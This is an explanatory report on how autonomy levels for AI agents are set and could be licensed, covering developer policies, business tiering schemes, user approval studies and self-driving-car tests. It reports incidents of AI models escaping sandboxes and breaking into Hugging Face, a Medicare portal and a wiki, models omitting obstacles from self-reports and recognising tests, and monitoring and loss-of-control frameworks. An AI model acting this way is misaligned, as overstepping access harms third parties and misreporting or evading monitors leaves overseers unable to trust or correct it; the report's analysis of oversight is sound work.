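# Who decides when an AI agent may act with more autonomy, and how agents could be tested and licensed

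## What it means to give an AI agent more autonomy

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. For example, an employee might give an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip. The agent would find the amount and vendor on each one and submit the claim through the employer's expense system.

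Someone has to decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. This decision matters more than it did for chatbots, which mostly cause harm when a person acts on a bad answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, notes that agents can cause harm directly.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, a system that accomplishes tasks independently for someone, with Anthropic's, a model that directs its own process and tool use. The lack of a settled definition has practical effects. The paper cites a study in which people working with agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

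### Capability, agency and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends largely on the tools the agent can use. An agent that does sums in the background all day, unsupervised and with only a calculator, has a great deal of autonomy but little agency. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a bank account has much more agency, but little autonomy if it has to check with its user at every step.

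Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agency on its own scale. At the bottom is a model that works only on the text in front of it. Above that come harmless local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. Payments and final submissions sit at the top because they are hard to undo. Who authorised an action does not affect whether it can be reversed. For example, a non-refundable ticket stays non-refundable even if the traveller approved the purchase. Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as separately adjustable, but Safin and Balta argue that in regulated work the two constrain each other, so an agent should have narrower tools when a person has less chance to catch its mistakes. They base this on design reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector, and do not measure how strong the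 link is.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's autonomy in use depends on more than its capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or a person stopped it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without the jumps at each new model release that would be expected if capability alone explained the growth. Newer users also let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The figures cover a single product, used mostly by programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check. Still, they suggest that the developer, who chooses the default and the available settings, shares control over an agent's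 autonomy with the users who adjust them.

### One trip at five levels

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea machines, and the car industry has a well-known set for automated driving. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents, each named for the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They use a research report as their example, but the levels also apply to tasks that involve spending money, such as booking a trip. Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon for a two-day conference and can spend £600. The model, the tools (a browser, a calendar, a payment card) and the request stay the same at every level.

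At level 1 the traveller is the operator. She decides to fly out the evening before, opens the airline's site and asks the agent to list flights that land before nine, or to summarise a hotel's cancellation terms. The agent may suggest a hotel, but nothing happens until she accepts the suggestion. She makes the whole plan and decides questions of preference, such as whether saving £60 is worth a dawn departure.

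At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts an itinerary and she edits it. She may book the hotel herself, because she knows the neighbourhood, and leave the flights to the agent. They work from a shared record of progress, and if she sees the agent filling in the wrong dates, she can take over and finish the form.

At Level 3, the agent takes the lead. It draws up the plan, does most of the work and asks the traveller for information it lacks, such as whether she can tolerate a connection and how far she is willing to walk to the venue. She can comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but she may no longer be able to take over and make the booking herself. The agent still stops to get her consent before it pays.

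At level 4, the agent makes the choices and the user approves or refuses them. Before it starts, she can list the actions that need her approval, such as payments and logins. An agent booking a trip then picks the flight and hotel without asking what she would like and presents a completed checkout page. If she refuses, it comes back with something else. Feng and colleagues distinguish this from level 3, where the agent asks the user what she wants. Her protection at level 4 depends on how complete her list is. If it leaves something out, the agent has to work out for itself which actions are consequential, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open.

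At level 5 the traveller loses the veto as well. The agent chooses and pays, and it finds another hotel if the first sells out halfway through. She can read the activity log, but she can intervene only by using an emergency off switch, which does not recover a fare the agent has already paid.

Products on sale at the end of 2025 differed on that last step. In Staufer and colleagues' index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, proceeded alone once the user had started it. A single product can also span several levels, as ChatGPT Agent did from level 2 to level 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not foresee when an ordinary request will set off actions with real consequences.

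The labels don't specify whether the user is a person or how well people fill the role. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so if a company's travel software calls on a separate booking agent, the "approver" of the purchase may be another program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused the one plainly dangerous command among their routine requests for approval.

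Public authorities have begun to use the scale. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses the same five roles and credits them to Feng and colleagues. In its examples, AI at the operator level summarises a product's terms, and at the approver level it prepares a transfer for the customer to sign off. Mills describes two of the roles differently, however. Mills's observer sets limits in advance and the system acts within them, whereas Feng and colleagues' observer has only the log and the off switch. Feng and colleagues' consultant is a user who advises an agent that leads, but in Mills's executive summary the AI recommends and the person decides. A rule that named only a level would therefore be ambiguous, so rules would also have to state which controls the person keeps.

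### Ready for which task, where, and at what level

Whether an agent is ready for more autonomy depends on the task, the setting and the level of autonomy. An agent can be ready to buy refundable train tickets unsupervised but not to submit a visa application, even if a person approves the final step. If the task, setting or level changes, readiness has to be judged again, which is why Feng and colleagues propose tying autonomy certificates to a particular configuration and environment.

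In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an internal procedure they designed at ExxonMobil for deciding how much autonomy to allow an AI system. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, which limits the level of autonomy the company might allow. They then choose a permitted level based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. The central step in their flowchart is the question "Is the risk acceptable?" If the answer is still no at the lowest level, where a person invokes every task, the system goes back for redesign.

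The company applied this to two systems and held both one level below what they could technically do. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person watches it and approves the consequential steps. The company lets it act at all because engineers can check its output against the true record and reverse its repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and an engineer who installs the wrong size of equipment down a well cannot undo the mistake. The more capable system got more freedom, but the company based its decisions on how easily people could check the work and how serious a mistake would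 be.

The question in the flowchart has two parts. The first is how often the agent will fail at this task and how badly, a factual matter that tests and operating records can show at least roughly. The second is how much failure is acceptable and to whom, which depends on what people value and who should carry the risk, so testing can't settle it.

Suppose, for illustration, that testing shows the agent books the wrong date once in 200 trips, at an average loss of £300. The expected loss is £1.50 a trip. A firm that books 10,000 trips a year can expect 50 wrong bookings and a loss of £15,000, which it may accept in return for the staff time it saves. Someone flying to a parent's funeral can't average the loss over many trips, and may want to check the date before the agent pays. The firm and the traveller can agree on the failure rate and still disagree about whether the agent should book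 without approval. More testing would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of the nearly one million actions in its sample appeared irreversible, as classified by its own model. That is roughly 8,000 actions, and whether the number is small enough depends on what they were and whom they affected. Testers also have to make value judgements before they can count failures, such as whether a booking with a nine-hour layover is a failure or merely a poor choice.

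Company procedures can most easily overlook the question of "to whom". *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, points out that the person using an agent is not always the one who chose its autonomy level, benefits from it or answers for the consequences. An employer might set the travel agent to level 5 to save money, and the employee could be left in Lisbon without a room. Mills would decide when a person takes control according to risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks. But he also doubts that full autonomy would suit "UK societal appetites", which a regulator has to learn about from the public.

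### Licence, certificate, registration, approval

People use several words loosely for letting an agent do more, and the words differ in legal force. A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. For example, even a skilled driver commits an offence by driving on the road without a driving licence.

A certificate is an assessor's statement that something meets a standard, and it is compulsory only if a law or a customer requires it. Website security certificates work this way, and Feng and colleagues call them the closest analogy to their proposal. A site's owner can usually do without one, but browsers will then show warnings that drive visitors away.

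Registration puts a name on an official list. Police can use a car's number plate to find its registered keeper, but the register doesn't show that the keeper can drive. Similarly, a register of AI agents could show who is responsible for an agent that no one has tested.

Company approval, such as ExxonMobil's procedure, is a private decision, like an employer's rule that staff may spend up to £100 on the company card without asking. Such approval can be careful and well informed, but the organisation that gives it also gains from the work, and outsiders who bear the risk usually have no say.

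Several parties could decide how much autonomy an agent has. The developer, which builds the model or the agent, chooses which levels of autonomy exist and which is the default, and usually knows most about how the agent fails. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, sets its permissions and knows the setting. The user can tighten or loosen the remaining controls. A professional body, such as a medical or engineering institute, could set standards for what its members may delegate. A regulator could, within its powers, test agents, attach conditions and withdraw permission. Only a legislature can legally require a licence to run an agent, or empower a regulator to require one. It also has the strongest claim to decide how much risk some people may impose on others. For most agents today, developers, deployers and users make these decisions among themselves.

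## How developers, businesses and users decide today

### The developer's two decisions

A developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and then how often the product built on that model will stop and ask the user. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed procedures for the first decision, partly because some laws now require them. Developers mostly make the second decision by choosing a default setting.

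Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses autonomy in two places. The first covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and covertly enough to make sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The second is a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

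Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions would stop a public reader from judging the conclusions. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

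Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer promise. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change also means that the promise lasted only as long as the company's leadership thought it wise, since the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them.

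OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One of its categories is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework uses tiers to rate this risk. A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. A tier 2 model matches an expert on long tasks and can evade several methods of detection. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, runs alone for extended periods, and can escape control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. It makes a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a new threshold. OpenAI itself decides how much remaining risk is acceptable,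 and it does not deploy a model whose risk exceeds that level.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release, with a board committee overseeing the process. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. Even a Critical rating does not by itself block a release, however. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, with stronger protections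 described in its *Safety overview*.

Developers also publish a system card with each major model, which describes its tests and safeguards. According to the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A user who no longer approves each step depends on those reports. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

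Hardly any of this applies to everyday decisions, such as whether an agent may pay for a hotel without asking, because the harm from a wrong booking would be far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. The developer makes these decisions through the product's default settings. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve every action unless they changed the setting. Later that year, Anthropic changed the default to auto mode, in which the agent no longer asks about each action. OpenAI monitors agents built on its models for signs that they have misread their instructions, and can stop a conversation. But *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its documentation for developers, warns that this check can miss problems and tells businesses to keep human approval for consequential actions. Businesses have to decide for themselves which actions are consequential.

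### How a business promotes an agent

Most teams give an AI agent either full access or read-only access, according to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm. AWS proposes levels of autonomy between the two. Every new agent would start at the lowest level, however well it did in tests, and move up by building a record at work.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to move up into it | What the agent may do |
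|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probation | 0–40 | (starting point) | Read and list information |
| 2. Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| 3. Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| 4. Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything; people audit afterwards |

The score is a weighted average over the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy (completing the task correctly) counts for 25 percent. Safety (staying within permitted tools and boundaries), consistency (using tools in a predictable pattern) and compliance (following the rules and reasoning before acting) count for 20 percent each. Efficiency counts for 15 percent.

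To be promoted, an agent has to keep its score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. It loses the tier when its score falls to the bottom of that tier. The gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching repeatedly between two sets of permissions.

AWS sets a separate minimum for safety because an average can hide a serious weakness. An agent with 60 for safety and full marks on everything else would average 92, which would otherwise be enough to keep full autonomy. An agent drops a tier at once, whatever its average, if it falls below the safety minimum or if the system detects an attempt to slip hostile instructions into its input. Software outside the agent enforces its permissions, so they hold even if the agent tries to exceed them. When one agent delegates a task to another, the action gets the lower of their two tiers.

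The business also tests each new version of the agent before it goes live, including after any change to its instructions, configuration or tools. One unauthorised tool use in the hostile test cases blocks the release. Once the agent is live, the system mixes a few dummy cases with known answers into its traffic.

This is much more careful than an all-or-nothing choice, and demotion is automatic, so no manager has to argue for it. But 50 actions is a short record. If each booking counts as one action, the travel agent that books the wrong date once in 200 trips has about a 78 percent chance of completing 50 bookings without that mistake. Rare, expensive errors are the most likely to be missing from the record when the agent is promoted.

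The tier also applies to all of an agent's tasks. AWS mentions that agents now handle refunds and account deletions. An agent that reached tier 4 by handling refunds well would also gain the power to delete accounts, unless the business wrote a separate rule. ExxonMobil's procedure, by contrast, started from whether people could check and reverse the particular task. AWS, which sells the platform that runs the scheme, presents it as a design and reports no results from a company that has used it.

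### What users do with the choice

The AWS scheme takes one signal directly from people. If operators reject 30 percent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot rise above 70. This works only if operators read what they approve, because an operator who approves everything never lowers the cap and so helps to promote the agent.

Anthropic's 2026 study of millions of interactions gives some idea of how users behave. Some of the interactions took place in Claude Code and others through the interface that companies use to build Anthropic's models into their own software. The researchers observed what people did, without assigning anyone to a setting. The longest 0.1 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from an instruction until it next stops) lasted over 45 minutes. The median was about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study.

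As users gained experience, the share of sessions they ran on automatic approval roughly doubled, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that new users interrupted on about 5 percent of turns and experienced users on about 9 percent. Because approval is measured by session and interruption by turn, the two figures can't be combined into a total amount of oversight. Anthropic's own summary describes a change in how people oversee agents, from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed.

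That explanation is plausible, and it would be good news if it held generally, but there are others. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, as Anthropic notes, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had done so within a few months. Such heavy users may have been more confident from the start. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often and so give them more reason to interrupt. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people finding a setting they had wanted all along, because manual approval was the default.

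Users who keep manual approval nearly always say yes. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, puts the approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests at 93 percent. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may well deserve approval. Anthropic's controlled study is more telling because it included a plainly dangerous command, which few testers refused. The rest either didn't read it or didn't recognise the danger. For many people, approving every step may protect them less than it appears to, and an experienced user who watches the work and interrupts may be a better supervisor.

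Based on its findings, Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on making intervention possible and to avoid rigid controls, according to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a short digest of the study. This approach suits programming, where a user can usually undo a bad change. It is less convincing for payments or account deletions, where intervening a minute late achieves nothing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding rigid controls, since they would restrict the agent it sells.

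### Speed, and the gaps in what insiders know

Still, there is a serious case for leaving these decisions with the people who make them now, because they can see what an agent is doing and stop it within minutes, which no outside authority could do. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

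OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The responsible teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

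In September a model in training reached the internet again. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report about the company's own account.

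Insiders can act this quickly only on activity they have chosen to monitor. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the designers already knew what had happened, but it suggests that OpenAI could have built a system capable of stopping the attack.

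OpenAI was monitoring its own models on its own computers, but when a product passes through several companies, knowledge of its risks is divided among them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis from Queen Mary University of London, describes a chain from developer to deployer to user to recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the models for the settings where harm happens, but often have less technical skill. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of weaknesses found earlier in the chain.

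Suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes confuses American and British dates. A travel company that doesn't know this adds a payment tool, and a customer uses the service to get to a funeral. All three could act sensibly, and the customer could still miss the funeral because the model misread the date. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why such warnings might not be passed on. Companies keep the information confidential or don't realise they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk exists only once someone combines the parts, so there is no earlier warning to pass on.

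So no party in the chain is well placed to approve the whole system. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, and give developers and deployers a share based on what they knew and could have prevented. They rely on legal reasoning and do not measure how often warnings get lost. Their argument also gives only limited support for outside control, because a regulator would start with even less information than the companies and would need the power to demand it from each of them.

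### The Medicare breach and the late notice

Some of the people an agent affects are outside the chain of developers, businesses and users. On 19 June 2026 (Australian time), OpenAI was using an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public material.

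OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

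OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying "our models took actions we did not intend." OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged to him that the company's protocols were not good enough.

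The government's own record was mixed. Its systems had not detected the intrusion, and the OpenAI email went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An authority that wants companies to report quickly also needs staff ready to receive their reports.

Those failings do not explain why the agency was unaware of the breach between 12 August and 10 September, while OpenAI knew about it. The portal's operator could not fix a weakness it did not know about. OpenAI said the direct harm was small, but OpenAI alone decided how long the agency would remain at risk.

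Another case, in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, raises the same concern about disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In September it published its own reporting framework, which for security reasons allows more time for reporting cases that affect third parties.

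The release procedures described earlier could not have prevented the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches, because both happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. No customer had approved anything, and no deployer had set permissions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also entered real organisations' systems during safety tests. It also reports an incident in the UK government's AI Security Institute's own testing, so handing the tests to a public body would not by itself make them safe.

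The developer therefore has to keep the power to stop its own agents, since nobody else can do it in minutes. This does not mean it should decide alone how much risk strangers will bear, or when to tell them. In its scaling policy, Anthropic similarly reserves release decisions for its own executives, but says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

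## The driving test as a model, and what self-driving cars have shown

In most countries, nobody may drive alone until an examiner has watched them drive. The examiner doesn't sell cars, gains nothing from a pass and applies the same criteria to everyone. That makes the driving test an obvious model for anyone who wants outsiders to decide when an AI agent may work unsupervised. Engineers and lawmakers have also spent more than a decade adapting the test to self-driving cars.

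### What the examiner takes for granted

According to Sivak and Schoettle's *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015), most driving tests check candidates' eyesight, knowledge of the rules of the road and ability to handle a car. The eyesight and rules tests take place indoors, and only the handling test involves driving.

The driving test can be short because it covers only the things on which people differ. A candidate will probably never meet a flooded road or a fallen power line during the test, and the examiner does not need to arrange one, because almost anyone who can pass would recognise the danger. Sivak and Schoettle note that no US state tests this kind of pattern recognition, presumably because all humans are good at it. The examiner also does not check whether the candidate understands that a child may follow a ball into the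 road.

The driving test is a weak filter even for people. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers*, a guide to improving the American road test, says that current exams do not predict driving safety well. Shaun Helman of TRL, a British transport research company, says that most American teenagers pass within two attempts and that about a third of them then crash in their first year. Much of the protection against unsafe drivers comes from a minimum age (a rough stand-in for maturity, which no test measures), limits on new drivers, insurance premiums, traffic police, and courts that can take a licence away. A scheme for machines that copied only the exam would lack most of that protection.

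### Testing a car like a learner

Sivak and Schoettle thought self-driving cars should take a test, partly because the cars' sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, much as people's abilities differ. The test would also have to cover the perceptual abilities that examiners take for granted in people. They saw that it would be awkward to mark, because human drivers often break the speed limit slightly when joining a fast road, and a car that refuses to do so may be a hazard. They asked whether a car would have to obey the law or break it to pass.

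They doubted that a car should progress from easy conditions to hard ones as a learner does. Driving by day helps prepare a teenager to drive at night, but a car without the right sensors will not see better in the dark after a million daytime miles. They would still allow a provisional licence that excluded driving at night or in snow, for example, until an improved version of the car passed an unrestricted test.

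Jason Levine, who then ran the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, proposed that self-driving cars pass a series of checks rather than a single exam. In his proposal, described in Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019), a panel of outside experts, paid for by applicants' fees, would examine the simulations and safety criteria before any road test.

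The most developed proposal comes from Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing self-driving vehicles. In October 2024 he called for a national American test (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). A car would have to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign and give way to a small pedestrian. American companies certify their own systems, but Liu said Europe and China already use third-party tests. He argued that a basic test should be easy for any company confident enough to deploy its cars widely.

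*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in two parts. The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, for example, the researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and calculated how hard a car would have to brake in each to avoid a crash. The hardest test cases require braking as sharp as the most extreme 1 percent in the human data. The car attempts every case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

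The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, is meant to find dangers that nobody thought to put in the exam. The car drives whole trips through simulated traffic in which other drivers behave badly far more often than real ones do. The researchers correct for this exaggeration with importance sampling, which weights each crash by P/Q, where P is the probability of that situation on real roads and Q is its probability in the simulator. If the simulator makes a dangerous swerve 1,000 times more common, a crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic, provided that the simulated traffic is realistic. With human-like drivers only, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

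The team tried both parts on Autoware, a free driving system that is widely used in research and may well be weaker than commercial ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware showed 6 of 14 competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It never hit a pedestrian who used a marked crossing, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere 79 percent of the time. An examiner who saw a person stop properly at a crossing would assume they would also brake for someone in the middle of the street. That assumption fails for Autoware, so a test for machines has to be much longer than one for people.

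The choice of cases also matters. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also reported six passes out of 14, but not the same six. In 2025 Autoware failed when a car cut in or drifted over from the next lane, and passed when it turned left or joined a roundabout itself. In 2026 all four results were reversed. The number of cases had changed for several manoeuvres (the left turn went from 53 to 91), which may explain part of the difference. A licensing body that relied on a single set of cases could pass or fail a system by chance.

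Commercial systems have had less public scrutiny. A Tesla passed all ten cases the team ran on Mcity's track, but these covered only two manoeuvres. Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire write in an opinion piece for The Hill, *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, that they have put a range of commercial systems through the exam part and found several faults that required software changes.

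In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, a *Science Robotics* article, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines such as driving tests may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. That is plausible, since most adults know what passing a driving test involves and few could follow a software audit. But trust is useful only if the system deserves it, and people already trust an exam that predicts crashes poorly. A familiar test could reassure the public about a machine because they assume that skill in one situation carries over to the next, as examiners assume with human drivers.

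### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has put a version of the idea into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that satisfies "the self-driving test". The Act defines this test but leaves open how officials examine the vehicle. A vehicle satisfies the test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and that feature can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching it or the road in order to step in immediately. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

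A vehicle can satisfy the test in one place but not another. Each authorisation must therefore specify the locations and circumstances it covers, and whether the vehicle needs a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over when asked.

Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer overall. Both houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect.

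The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and operating only within the limits of the vehicle's design. The department considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

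The department decided to judge self-driving cars by their behaviour rather than by a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to test against such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for machines. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane-keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as an examiner. In workshops that the British department commissioned, members of the public also described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and responded well when one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. This fits the argument by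 Pfotenhauer and colleagues about familiar routines, though the workshops did not compare an exam with a checklist.

Every authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to keep the vehicle up to standard. The Act also allows ministers to license operators for journeys with no user-in-charge. These operators would have to detect problems on the road and deal with them.

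While a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is not held responsible for how it drives, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, a summary by the law firm Ashfords. If the car needs to hand back control, regulations must aim to ensure that it gives the person a warning they can perceive and enough time to respond, and that it copes safely if they do nothing. Many AI agents, by contrast, rely on the user to catch mistakes when approving an action.

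The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer satisfies the test or commits a traffic infraction, or if the company breaches a requirement. Suspicion is enough for a temporary suspension while officials investigate.

Most of this is not yet in place. The government expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which summarises a minister's letter to Parliament. In the meantime, the government has opened a pilot scheme for driverless taxis and buses. The Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) invited applications from 22 May and promised strict safety checks. Operators also need the consent of the local transport authority.

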